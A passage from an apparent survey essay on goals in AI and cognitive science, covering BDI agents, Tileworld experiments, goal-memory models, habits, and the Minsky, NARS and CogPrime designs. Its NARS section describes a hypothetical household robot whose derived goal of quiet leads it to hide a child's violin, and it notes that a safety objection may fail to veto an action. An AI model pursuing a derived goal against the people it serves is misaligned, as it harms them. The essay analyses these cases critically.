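Simon, who had helped write GPS, was unconvinced. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argue that the supposed alternatives to symbolic AI are themselves symbolic. They count any pattern that stands for something as a symbol, even if it isn't a word or a conscious thought. By that definition, Pengi's marker for "the bee I am attacking" is a symbol, and attacking the bee looks much like a goal. The internal signals that stand for obstacles in Brooks's robots are symbols too. They also say that conventional symbolic programs already coped with fast-changing tasks. To the extent that the new systems did have limited representations, Vera and Simon saw little prospect of extending those systems to complex tasks.

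The strongest answer is William Clancey's reply in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. *Situated Action* (Clancey, 1993) accuses Vera and Simon of a category error because they treat processes inside a brain or robot as the same kind of thing as the symbols that people write and read. Clancey separates what a designer reads into a robot's internal structures from what those structures are for the robot. For example, when Agre and Chapman label a signal "the bee I am attacking", they can ask whether the label is a good one and change it, but Pengi can't ask this. "Symbol system" is too coarse a term if it covers both the symbols people use and the signals inside Pengi.

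Each side is partly right. Pengi's behaviour depends on markers that track bees, so it is hard to deny that it represents something. But a broad definition of "symbol" doesn't give every such system a goal. Herbert's behaviour looks purposeful, but Herbert, unlike the tea robot, has no explicit goal that an engineer could change from "can" to "cup". Pengi lies in between, since it marks a target but has the reason for attacking it wired into its gates. Peter Slezak also sees merit on both sides in *Situated cognition*, where he writes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated-action claims but overlooked an important reading of them.

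### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave plans a more modest role in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. Someone who weighed all her options at every moment would get nothing done, so people settle some questions in advance and normally leave them settled.

For Bratman, this is the difference between an intention and a desire. A host can want both to stay at home on Sunday and to go to a concert, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to have guests for tea, she has a reason to turn down the concert ticket and to work out how to get milk. She doesn't reconsider the invitation every few minutes, but she will if a guest falls ill. Her plan is also partial, so she can wait until Sunday to decide which cups to use. Suchman had observed that plans are vague, and on Bratman's account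 this is partly why they are useful.

AI researchers built these ideas into belief-desire-intention agents, or BDI agents. A typical one repeats this cycle:

1. Update its beliefs from what it senses.
2. Work out which desires it could act on, given those beliefs.
3. Commit to some of them as intentions, and normally ignore options that conflict with intentions it already has.
4. Pick a ready-made partial plan for an intention, and carry out the next step.
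5. Drop any intention that it has achieved or now believes to be impossible.

Many of these systems still use goal stacks, one for each intention, but other parts of the agent decide when to start a stack, which one to work on and when to discard one. Michael Georgeff and colleagues used an early system of this type to diagnose faults in a simulation of the space shuttle's thrusters. As with Soar and Pengi, people had to supply the knowledge, in this case a library of plans.

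### How often should an agent reconsider?

Bratman's account leaves open how firmly an agent should stick to its intentions. To study this question, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated robot and a simulated world, both with adjustable settings, which they described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). They expected the best strategy to depend on the world. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991).

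Kinny and Georgeff tested an agent in a grid world where holes appear, last for a while and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it disappears. They varied how fast the world changed compared with the agent, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps it took before reconsidering its plan. They measured the agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it scored.

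The two extremes were a bold agent, which always finished its current plan before making another, and a cautious agent, which reconsidered after every step. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and planning takes as long as two steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units of time, while the cautious agent plans before each of its ten steps and arrives after 30. But if the hole disappears after the bold agent's third step, the agent still walks the remaining seven steps to an empty cell.

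In slowly changing worlds, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Both types scored a smaller share of the points as the world sped up. When it changed fast enough, cautious agents outscored bold ones, which kept heading for holes that had disappeared and passing up new ones nearby. Caution worked less well when planning took longer.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that stayed committed but reacted to particular events. A bold agent did better if it replanned when its target hole disappeared, and better again if it also responded when a nearer hole appeared. This finding is more useful than the comparison between bold and cautious agents. Ideally an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it can't be sure of that without reconsidering. A quick test, such as whether the hole is still there, gets much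 of the benefit with little computation.

The experiment has limits. The grid contained one kind of opportunity, the agent could easily tell whether a hole was still there, and Kinny and Georgeff chose which events it should react to. A host would find it harder to list every event that should make her reconsider the tea.

### What replanning can and can't repair

The empty kettle and the vanished hole are problems for plans that a system makes once and never revises. Checking conditions and replanning fixes both problems. Shakey could do this in the early 1970s, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 does it constantly. Criticism of rigid plans therefore applies to some planning systems, not to planning in general.

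Planning takes time, and revising the plan doesn't remove that delay. A penguin with a bee in the next cell is better off with a ready-made reaction. Brooks, Agre and Chapman were right that much competent behaviour can come from such reactions, and that a general system would need many of them.

Every new plan also relies on the system's description of the world. The photocopier's program could have gone through its steps a thousand times a second and still displayed the wrong instruction, because its description included nothing about the loose sheets in the users' hands. It needed another sensor, or a question such as "Have you already made your master copy?" This failure does come from planning itself, because a planner can take account only of what its description includes. But reactive systems have the same weakness. The robot Herbert closed its hand on whatever came between its fingers,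 and it could not detect that someone hadn't finished the drink.

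## How much of human thinking is organised by goals

Critics of goal-and-subgoal systems claim that much thinking is not the pursuit of goals. Psychologists have gathered evidence on this by asking people to talk while they solve puzzles, timing their moves, interrupting them, and messaging them at random moments to ask what they were doing. Most of this evidence supports the view that people use goals and subgoals when they think, but it gives much less support to the goal stack. It is also consistent with a good deal of activity that no current goal directs.

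### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon meant GPS partly as a theory of how people think, and they tested it by recording what people said while working on a problem. From the recording they inferred how a person pictured the problem and which steps she took. They then looked for rules that would produce the same steps and turned those rules into a computer program. If the program made roughly the same moves as the person, they accepted it as an explanation of her behaviour.

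One of Simon and Newell's puzzles was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to match the other nine letters to the other nine digits. In their article *Human Problem Solving* (1971), they estimate that trying five a minute would take a month, yet many people finish within ten minutes. Solvers work on whichever column they know most about. In the last column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is 0, E is 9. People find the digits in roughly the order that this method predicts.

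Some recordings contain explicit subgoals. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) quotes a person working on the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles that GPS solved. The person reasons that disc 4 has to go to peg 3, that disc 3 is in the way and must go to peg 2, and that disc 1 has to move before that. The tea robot builds its goal stack in the same way. People also take longer to make a move in this puzzle when they have to set more subgoals first.

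By 1970, however, Simon and Newell had decided that means-ends analysis was only one way people use the structure of a problem to narrow their search. They also reported their critics' complaints that detailed tests covered only three tasks (chess, logic proofs and letter sums) and that the theory covered only what happens after a person has settled on a way of seeing the problem.

Before people can search for a solution, they have to work out what the problem involves. In *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988), a nine-year-old has to get three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds across a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. She talks only about the men, the boat and sailing, though nobody told her to ignore the current or that the men couldn't swim across. She defined the problem herself, whereas Ernst and Newell had to do this for GPS by writing out its states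 and operators.

### How far problem solving extends

Anderson makes a much broader claim, that problem solving organises human thought. He starts with the problem that a rat may learn every path in a maze, but something still has to turn this knowledge into running. The psychologist Edward Tolman said in the 1930s that goals do this, but he did not explain how, and a critic accused him of leaving his rat buried in thought. Anderson answers that a problem-solving method uses what the animal knows to select the action that will bring it closer to its goal. He considers means-ends analysis the most important such method in people and believes that humans and other primates are born with it.

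He admits that a lot of mental activity, such as adding up a restaurant bill, doesn't feel like problem solving. Newell had replied that routine activity has the same organisation and only needs less search. When something unfamiliar turns up, people move smoothly into searching. If the kettle won't switch on, for example, the host starts looking for the reason.

This is plausible, but it doesn't establish Anderson's claim. The host's reaction shows that she can call on a goal when her routine fails, but not that the goal was directing her hands while the routine was going well. And if "problem solving" includes activity with no search in it, the claim risks merely describing behaviour in terms of goals, without showing that goals guide it.

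Newell and Simon's way of studying thought had meanwhile begun to lose influence. Ohlsson (2012), who trained in their method, gives several reasons in *The Problems with Problem Solving*. Each analysis explained how one person solved one problem, and people took such different routes that nobody knew how to combine the results into a general law. The work was also very slow. Newell and Simon spent 95 pages on a single 20-minute recording of the DONALD puzzle.

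GPS also failed as a general account of human strategy. People often work forwards or reason by analogy. James Greeno found in 1974 that they solve the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle in short runs of forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that GPS would use. The program's table of differences was also hard to interpret, because a person facing an unfamiliar problem can't have learned from experience which action removes which difference.

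Newell and Simon then looked for generality in cognitive architecture, a line of work that includes Soar. This work succeeded, but it led researchers to focus on processes lasting about 50 milliseconds. Ohlsson writes that problem solving becomes invisible at that scale, "like an elephant viewed from one inch away".

He doesn't think anyone has refuted Newell and Simon's central idea of search guided by rules of thumb. In his view, any system that solves an unfamiliar problem must try something, judge the outcome and try something else if it goes badly. That supports the defenders of goals, because judging an outcome requires something to judge it against. But if every problem solver must work this way, we learn little about how the human mind in particular is built by finding that people do.

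### Where people put their subgoals

More recent experiments give many people comparable tasks, which avoids the problem of combining individual recordings. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making their routes much longer. Someone walking from work to the post office might first head for a café she knows, because she can easily plan both halves of the trip.

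Suppose that a person at location *s* considers a subgoal *z*. Planning the way there produces a route of some length and takes some computing time, so the value of choosing *z* is

*R*(*s*, *z*) = −(expected length of route + expected planning time).

The values of successive stages add up until the person reaches the final goal. The best set of subgoals has the highest total, averaged over all the trips she may have to make. Which set is best depends on how she plans. A subgoal halfway along saves work if she searches outward in every direction, but it slows her down if she wanders at random, because she might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

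Correa and colleagues tested the theory on networks of eight locations, each marked by a picture. They drew 30 networks at random from 1,676 suitable ones and gave each participant one. The participants made 30 longer trips between locations that had no direct link, with short trips in between. On each trip they saw only the links from their current location, though the full map appeared between trips. Afterwards they answered questions about ten trips, such as which location they would visit on the way and which they would set as a subgoal. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated well enough for the researchers to include them.

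Among the theories that derive subgoals from an ideal, the one based on the effort of planning predicted people's answers best. It assumed a planner that tries all routes up to a certain length, then all slightly longer ones, and stores only the current route. A simple rule, which picks the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places, predicted the answers even better. Such locations are similar to the bottlenecks that McGovern and Barto used to find doorways for a learning program. People may use something like this rule as a shortcut.

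The subgoals people named matched the routes they had taken only slightly more often than chance. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent if they had chosen among those routes at random. The study also relied on people's own reports, and the instructions told them that setting subgoals might help. It is therefore much better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they use them unprompted.

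### Goals as ordinary memories

None of these results requires a goal stack. A stack returns an old goal perfectly however long ago it was stored, while human memory is usually less reliable. Anderson's ACT-R architecture still had such a stack. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that these stacks were at first a convenience that let researchers study how people order their steps without needing a theory of memory. Other psychologists then began to treat the stack as a discovery about the mind.

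Altmann and Trafton switched off ACT-R's stack and left its goals to ordinary memory. In their model every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour. Apart from random noise and help from reminders, the activation is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is how many times the person has called the goal to mind and *T* is how long ago she formed it. Suppose that the host forms the goal of making tea and calls it to mind ten times in the first second. Its activation is then ln(10), or 2.3. The telephone rings, and ten seconds later the tea goal has faded to 1.1. If she has just spent a second strengthening the goal of answering the phone, that goal stands at 2.3 and wins.

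The tea goal can become the most active goal again only with a cue that the host connected with it before the interruption. If the sight of the cup adds 1.5 to the goal's activation, it reaches 2.6. Rehearsing a goal for longer protects it, but the goal can then interfere with later thoughts. If the host had called the tea goal to mind twenty times over two seconds, its activation would still be about 1.75 ten seconds later, when she was trying to think about something else.

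Altmann and Trafton tested this on earlier data from the Tower of Hanoi. With four discs, the shortest solution takes 15 moves. On perfect solutions, people paused for 9.7 seconds before the first move, 6.6 before the ninth and 5.4 before the thirteenth, but for only 2.0 to 2.5 seconds before any even-numbered move. The long pauses come when a person has to plan how to free the largest disc still out of place, and they get shorter because each plan involves one disc fewer. The model accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in these times, and 95 per cent with five discs. When they stopped the model from retrieving old goals, the five-disc figure fell to 52 per cent, so its close fit depended on memory for goals.

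But a version of ACT-R with a stack fitted the times equally well. Only the memory model makes mistakes. The stack never returns a wrong goal, so that version always finds the shortest solution. In the memory model, random noise sometimes makes an old goal the most active, and the program then pursues the wrong goal.

| Average number of moves | Four discs | Five discs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 15 | 31 |
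| Model with a goal stack | 15 | 31 |
| Altmann and Trafton's model | 17.7 | 50.6 |
| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The result is impressive because Altmann and Trafton had set the model's parameters to fit the times and did not adjust them to fit the errors. Still, it consists of two averages from one puzzle, and the experimenters had guided people towards the strategy that the model uses. A stack with an added source of error might also come close to the observed errors, though it would no longer have the perfect memory that makes it a stack in the programmer's sense.

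Other evidence suggests that people don't keep their goals in a perfect stack. When the steps of a task can be done in several orders, people don't reliably return to their newest goal first. They also forget some kinds of goal more than others, typically a last step that remains after the main purpose is complete, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. In experiments by Hodgetts and Jones (2006), people interrupted in the middle of a similar puzzle needed extra time to recover their goal, and more time if the interruption was long or complex. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) applies the same approach to remembering to do something later.

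People can be slower to return to a task they have just left than to one they left earlier. This fits badly with Altmann and Trafton's account, in which a recent goal should be more active than an older one. They accept that the finding is puzzling, and point out that a goal stack doesn't explain it either.

ACT-R's developers reached similar conclusions. In 2001 Anderson and Scott Douglass published a model of the Tower of Hanoi that stored goals as ordinary memories, and the next version of ACT-R had no stack. That version kept one current goal in a buffer and had to retrieve any earlier goal from memory. Anderson and Douglass's model still linked each subgoal to the goal it served, so it could return to goals in the same order as a stack, though it could fail to recall them.

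So people can work through nested subgoals without a special structure that stores them. The host relies partly on cues in her kitchen, such as a click from the kettle or a cup on the counter, to remember what she was doing. She might forget the tea if she were moved to another room, whereas the tea robot would still have its stack.

### Habits

In puzzle experiments, the experimenter supplies the goal, so the results can't show how much of ordinary life is organised by goals. *Simulating activities* (Clancey, 2002) criticises researchers who model thought as problem solving for neglecting waiting, hunger, playful interaction and following someone down a street. Habits also challenge the view that thinking is organised by goals, and psychologists have a direct test for them.

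In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets, so that they no longer wanted them, and gave them the lever again. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing. The rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training now pressed less, as we would expect if they pressed to get pellets. Those that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. For these more heavily trained rats, pressing had become a habit that the lever triggered whether or not they wanted the pellets.

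The two kinds of control depend on different parts of the brain. Henry Yin and colleagues found in 2004 that rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still adjusted their behaviour when a reward lost its value, even after long training. Damage to the inner part made rats behave habitually even after brief training.

Results in humans are less consistent. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported in 2009 that people who had been trained for three days to press buttons for snacks kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas people trained for one day cut back. In five experiments published in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits in people by training them for longer. A year later, Robert Hardwick and colleagues found one possible reason. After people had practised one set of responses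 for days, they still gave an old response that was now wrong if they had to answer very quickly, but gave the right one if they had a little more time. It seems that people can form a habit and still usually act on their goal instead when they have enough time.

Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy (2002) used diary studies to estimate how much daily behaviour is habitual. Participants recorded once an hour what they were doing and thinking. About 43 per cent of the actions were ones that people performed almost daily and usually in the same place, often while thinking about something else. Amanda Rebar and colleagues (2025) messaged 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week and asked whether habit had started what they were doing. Participants said it had for 65 per cent of the behaviours. The two studies define habit differently, so the higher figure doesn't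 show that people have become more habitual.

Rebar and colleagues also found that 46 per cent of all behaviours, or about seven in ten of the habitual ones, were both triggered by habit and in line with what the person intended. Someone who fills the kettle every morning without deciding to may well want tea, and she probably acquired the habit because she wanted it on earlier mornings. If she still fills the kettle after her doctor has told her to give up tea, her current goal isn't controlling her behaviour. Only a test like Adams's can separate these cases, and diaries don't include one. People's reports of their own habits are also uncertain evidence, because it is hard to observe yourself doing something that needs little attention.

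Habits resemble options in reinforcement learning, which can become tables of what to do in each state, with no stored goal. A person may choose to make breakfast for a reason and then leave most of the steps to habit. Goals are still important in behaviour, but they organise less of it than Anderson's account suggests.

### Wandering thoughts

Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. Participants said yes 46.9 per cent of the time overall, and at least 30 per cent of the time during every activity on the list except making love.

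This is weaker evidence against goals than it may seem, because the question was about the current activity, so someone who worked out a holiday budget in the shower would count as wandering. In 2011 Benjamin Baird, Jonathan Smallwood and Jonathan Schooler studied what people think about when their attention drifts from an easy laboratory task. The thoughts were more often about the future than the past, and many involved planning for personal goals. Such thoughts interrupt one goal to serve another, which is hard to explain if goals are kept in a stack but easy if they are memories that cues can revive. For example, the host sees a calendar while the kettle boils and starts thinking about her sister's birthday.

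A stray thought, such as a tune or an old embarrassment, can come back without the person wanting anything from it, though one can always invent a purpose for it afterwards. To show that a goal caused the thought, a researcher would need to change the goal and see whether the thought changed too, which Killingsworth and Gilbert's method can't do.

Subtracting these percentages from 100 also doesn't show how much of life is goal-directed, because people can pursue goals while acting by habit or thinking about something else. Someone may wash up by habit while planning a birthday present, and so pursue two goals at once, a clean kitchen and a present.

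### Goals that people invent

Ohlsson lists another gap in the theory of problem solving, which can explain how a person divides a goal into subgoals but not where the top-level goal came from. The experimenter provides that goal in the laboratory, but elsewhere people have to find their own problems. One person may decide to build a flying machine while others never consider it.

Play is a good place to study how goals organise thinking because players take on goals they plainly don't need. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz had found that young children who act efficiently when they need something will, in play, choose ways of doing the same thing that take more effort than necessary. A child may hop to the door although walking is easier. In *In Praise of Folly* (2024), Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Schulz argue that being willing to adopt arbitrary goals helps people think. A new goal, even a silly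 one, gives a person a new problem, and the problem limits what she has to consider. She may then come up with plans and ideas that help her later, although she didn't take up the goal for that reason.

Play complicates the argument between critics and defenders of goals. It isn't the pursuit of a fixed top-level goal, so critics can cite it as evidence that a goal system leaves something out. But the hopping child has a definite goal and works hard at it. Goals organise her play once it starts, while something else, perhaps curiosity or boredom, leads her to set them.

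In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to describe such goals precisely. They put people in a simulated room of toys and furniture and asked them to make up games that one person could play and score. They translated 98 of the games into short programs. A program for a throwing game might specify how to arrange the room and award a point each time the player throws a ball from beside the door and it comes to rest in the bin. A computer can run the program on a record of someone's play to work out the score.

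These goals are much richer than a STRIPS condition such as "A is on B", because they can require events to happen in a certain order and can count partial success. The researchers also built a system that composes new programs of this kind. When its games resembled the general types that people had invented, human judges could not tell them from games made by people. But the researchers had written the programs' language by hand and had asked the participants to invent games, so the experiment is better evidence of what an invented goal contains than of why a child invents one unprompted.

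## Designs in which goals are one part of a mind

The hopping child needs both a goal and something that leads her to adopt it. Marvin Minsky, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel have each designed a mind that includes both. Goals direct much of what these minds do, while other processes start goals, weaken them or run without them.

### Minsky: a goal is something that is running

Minsky put draft chapters of *The Emotion Machine* online before publishing the book in 2006. In one of them, *Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), he complains that definitions such as "a goal is a thing one wants to achieve" are circular, because we then have to define wanting. He looks instead for a mechanism, and finds one in the means-ends analysis of GPS. He considers GPS the first machine to clearly show aim, resourcefulness and persistence. It had a target and several ways to get closer to it, and it kept applying them.

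Minsky calls such a process a difference-engine. A stored description of a warm room becomes an active goal only when a difference-engine starts working to make the room fit the description. Babies are born with a difference-engine for body temperature, which makes them sweat when hot and curl up and shiver when cold. An adult who notices she is sweating may start another one, with methods such as moving to a cooler room. Minsky suspects that every brain runs many difference-engines at once, including one for the lifelong attempt to become the person one wishes to be. He uses "goal" more loosely than the tea robot's builder would, since an aim can be as slight as a single property, such as that something hurts.

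Like GPS in the river puzzle, a difference-engine can't take a step that temporarily moves it further from its goal. Minsky thinks Newell and Simon gave up on the approach too early. He proposes to fix the problem by surrounding the difference-engine with other machinery.

*Falling in Love* (Minsky, 2005) describes that machinery as a cloud of hundreds or thousands of resources, which are processes that recognise patterns, hold knowledge, or form goals and plans. "Selectors" switch some sets of resources on and others off. Anger, for example, switches on fast and forceful reactions and suppresses caution. When Minsky's character Charles falls in love, he loses the resources that would normally find fault with his sweetheart, and his usual goals give way to ones he thinks she would like him to have. A change elsewhere in his mind has switched off his old goals, even though he hasn't achieved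 them or found them impossible, which are the usual reasons why a belief-desire-intention agent drops an intention.

Leaving every resource on would cause constant conflict, since nobody can walk and run at the same time. Minsky leaves the choice partly to "Critics", which recognise particular kinds of trouble and activate Selectors in response. *Thinking* (Minsky, 2005) suggests reasoning by analogy if a problem seems familiar, dividing it into parts if it is too difficult, and asking somebody for help if nothing works. Splitting a goal into subgoals is therefore one way to think among several. Soar also responds to obstacles, but always by creating a subgoal, whereas a Critic can change the whole style of thinking.

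Minsky says that many things people do come from processes with no goals, but his own example shows how hard it is to find a clear case. Joan is stuck on a report and wanders about her house "with no particular goal". She straightens an untidy pile of books, then has an idea and goes to her desk to write it down. Minsky then suggests that she may have been making rounds, controlled by Critics that keep her home tidy. A Critic that reacts to untidiness is very close to a goal of tidiness, and we can't tell from the story which of them Joan has, because Minsky invented it to illustrate a theory.

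### NARS: many goals and too little time

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, is a working program. He designed it on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing power for everything it has to do. It may receive a new goal at any moment, and its goals may conflict.

In *The self-organization of goals*, Wang distinguishes original goals, which somebody gives the system, from derived goals, which the system works out itself. If NARS has goal A and believes that B leads to A, then B becomes a candidate goal. The tea robot would put B straight on its stack. NARS first uses B to adjust a desire-value, which measures how desirable an event is given all the goals the system has considered so far, and it pursues the event only if this value is high enough. Otherwise it might act on one goal and ruin a more important one, like the father who spent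 the money he meant to keep.

A desire-value consists of two numbers. Frequency, *f*, is the share of the evidence that favours the event. Confidence, *c*, grows with the amount of evidence. If *p* units of evidence favour an event and *n* count against it, then in the simplest version

*f* = *p* / (*p* + *n*) and *c* = (*p* + *n*) / (*p* + *n* + 1).

NARS combines them into an expected desirability,

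*d* = *c* × (*f* − ½) + ½,

which is ½ when there is no evidence and moves towards 1 or 0 as evidence builds up on one side. The system acts if *d* is above a threshold, which its builders can raise to make it more cautious.

Suppose a household robot runs on NARS and has two original goals, "the guest has tea" and "the child is well". The child is a baby asleep in the next room, so the robot has derived the goal "the house is quiet". The kettle whistles. The amounts of evidence in the table are illustrative, and the threshold is 0.6.

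| Event | Evidence for | Evidence against | Expected desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle is on, considering only the tea | 4 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Kettle is on, considering quiet as well | 4 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Water is heating in a saucepan | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |

If the robot had decided to use the kettle as soon as it thought of it, it would have woken the baby. Once it considers the need for quiet, the kettle falls below the threshold. The saucepan has less evidence in its favour but none against it, so the robot uses it to make the guest's tea. This works only if the robot thinks of the baby in time. Wang accepts that NARS will sometimes act too soon, with consequences it did not expect.

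In small demonstrations, NARS has handled both derived and conflicting goals. One system had the goal of touching a finish line, met an obstacle, and derived the goal of jumping over it. Another, which controlled a car, had the goals of driving forward and not hitting pedestrians, and it braked when a pedestrian appeared. In both cases people had supplied background knowledge, such as the fact that the system could jump.

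### When a derived goal outlives its parent

In an ordinary program, a subroutine stops when the routine that called it no longer needs it. NARS treats a derived goal as independent from the start, so the goal competes for attention on its own merits and may outlast its parent. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described something similar in people, which he called functional autonomy. In the more extreme case, which Wang calls goal alienation, a derived goal becomes an end in itself and has little to do with its parent, or even works against it.

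Ten years later, the household robot may still have the goal of keeping the house quiet. This is a small nuisance if the robot only makes tea more slowly than it needs to, but if it hides the child's violin, the goal it derived for her sake is making her life worse.

Wang thinks a system with limited resources can't avoid this, because it would otherwise have to remember where every goal came from and check the whole history whenever it acted. Dropping a goal along with its parent can also be wasteful, because the robot would have to work out the need for quiet again every time the baby fell asleep.

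He also thinks alienation is the source of much that we admire. People play games and make music for fun, whatever purpose these activities once served, and many of the best scientists and athletes enjoy the work for its own sake. On this view, the motives that set humans apart from other animals are those that have moved furthest from their biological roots. These examples are good evidence that independent goals can be valuable. But a miser may also have started saving for a sensible reason, so a goal that becomes independent may not be worth having.

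Wang concludes that banning alienation would also rule out intelligence. He says a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be like a conventional computer, which does just what its users literally ask. His conclusion seems too strong, because there are options in between. A robot could check only its most influential derived goals, perhaps once a week, to see whether they still help the child. Such checks would miss some cases, since the robot's beliefs may be wrong, but they would take many fewer resources than keeping a complete history.

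In the forum discussion *Pei Wang*, one commenter also questions Wang's wish for vaguely specified goals, arguing that if an agent's goals can be formally defined, they are precise, and any vagueness lies in our description of them. This argument holds for the numbers in a desire-value, but "the child is well" can still be vague for the robot itself if the robot can't reliably tell how far it has succeeded.

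### CogPrime: background thinking and an economy of attention

CogPrime is Goertzel's design for a general AI, and he and his colleagues have built parts of it in the open-source software OpenCog. The first claim listed in *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) is that general intelligence can come from a system that spends "much of its resources" on seeking its goals, which leaves some for other things.

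The goal-directed part of the system looks for knowledge of the form "in this context, this procedure achieves this goal". Ambient processes run alongside it and serve no current goal. For example, one might search the system's memory for large patterns and store each as a new concept. These concepts may later help with a goal that the system didn't have when it formed them.

Both kinds of process need memory and computing time, which OpenCog allocates through an artificial economy. In *Economic Attention Allocation*, the OpenCog developer ferrouswheel describes how items of knowledge and the processes that use them earn wages for helping to achieve goals and pay rent for the resources they occupy. The currency is importance, and its total is fixed, so one item can gain importance only if others lose it.

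Suppose every item in the household robot's memory loses one unit per cycle as rent. The fact that a saucepan heats water earns five units in wages when the robot uses that fact to make tea. An ambient process has also recorded that the guest never takes sugar. This fact has earned nothing yet, but its ten units can keep it in the robot's attention for ten cycles. If someone asks the robot to bake for the guest within that time, the fact starts to earn wages; otherwise, it fades from attention.

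Goals therefore get a large share of attention without controlling all of it. The result depends heavily on the rent, because ambient discoveries vanish before any goal can use them if it is too high, and the system fills up with trivia if it is too low. *Economic Attention Networks* (Pitt, Ikle and colleagues, 2009) reported experiments with this economy in OpenCog, but examined it as an associative memory, which retrieves stored items from related cues. That is a much narrower job than dividing a whole mind's attention between its goals and everything else.

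### Reward as a tool

Many researchers would use a single measure of reward to govern such a system, as Sutton does in OaK. Goertzel objects to governing the whole mind this way, but not to calculating expected reward. His *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) uses expected reward to describe several of OpenCog's methods of reasoning and learning.

Goertzel argues in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* that averaging rewards throws information away. Suppose offering a guest advice gains ten points half the time and loses ten points the other half. Its expected reward is zero, the same as saying nothing. A system that keeps the good and bad cases apart might notice that the advice went badly whenever the guest had not asked for it. It could then split "offer advice" into two actions, depending on whether the guest asked. On this view, most of the useful thinking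 goes into deciding what counts as an action and what counts as a reward, before the system calculates the expected reward. OpenCog can store the reward function as ordinary knowledge, which both goal-directed and ambient thinking can revise.

A supporter of reward maximisation could answer that a good maximiser would also distinguish the cases, because this leads to better choices later. That seems right, so the example doesn't rule out a mind governed by reward. The harder case is a system that revises the reward itself, since it then needs some basis for preferring the new version.

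Goertzel answers with two very general aims from the philosopher David Weinbaum's theory of open-ended intelligence. Individuation means remaining a distinct individual over time. Self-transcendence means growing into something that one's earlier self could not have understood. The two conflict, which Goertzel regards as essential to a growing mind. But both aims are as abstract as Loosemore's "improve thyself", and they leave open what in the program decides whether a particular change is growth or damage.

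### Needs and moods for a conversational agent

Goertzel's group has since tried to make these ideas more precise. In 2025 Lian and Goertzel presented MetaMo, a framework that treats motivation as a combination of goals and modulators. Modulators are settings, such as arousal and focus, that change how a system thinks but not what it pursues. Individuation and self-transcendence, now called transcendence, are "overgoals" that sit above the ordinary goals.

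In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) adapt this to programs that talk with people. They note that belief-desire-intention systems don't explain where desires come from or why they grow stronger and weaker. Their agent has needs, including competence, reducing uncertainty, caring for the user and staying within legitimate bounds. It tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, whereas an agent that maximised care might give its user constant, unwanted attention. The pressure to act on a need falls as the need is met.

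In one worked example, a distressed student starts a session with an agent that acts as a meditation guide. The agent's need to care for her rises sharply, and its modulators make it alert and attentive to her. It chooses to show empathy and then lead a breathing exercise, though it could also choose to stay silent. A research assistant with the same mechanisms but different weights receives a broad request for literature on sleep and memory, and it asks a question to narrow the topic before it searches.

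To choose an action, the deliberate part of the agent scores each possible action separately for each goal and adds the weighted scores. Each goal's score is the geometric mean of the considerations in favour, reduced by any objections. If two considerations are rated 1 and 0.04, their geometric mean is 0.2, while their ordinary average is 0.52, so a high rating does less to offset a very low one. An objection of full strength reduces the goal's score to zero.

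Mikeda and Goertzel say that this gives safety objections something like a veto. But in their formula, an objection cancels only the contribution of its own goal. Even if an objection completely cancels the legitimacy goal's contribution, the action could still be chosen for its scores on competence and care, unless the designer attaches the same objection to those goals too.

MeTTaMo's developers describe it as a synthesis of ideas, not a complete implemented system. The project page *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to public code, but we can't judge from code alone how well an agent would behave.

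### What the designs have in common, and what has run

| | Minsky | NARS | CogPrime and OpenCog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the top-level goals? | Evolution supplies instincts, and upbringing adds ideals | Whoever gives the system its original goals | The designers |
| Can they change? | Yes. Selectors switch goals on and off, and people acquire new ones as they grow up | Yes. Original goals compete with derived ones and can lose their influence | Yes. The system can revise its goals, and the newest designs limit how fast its motivation changes |
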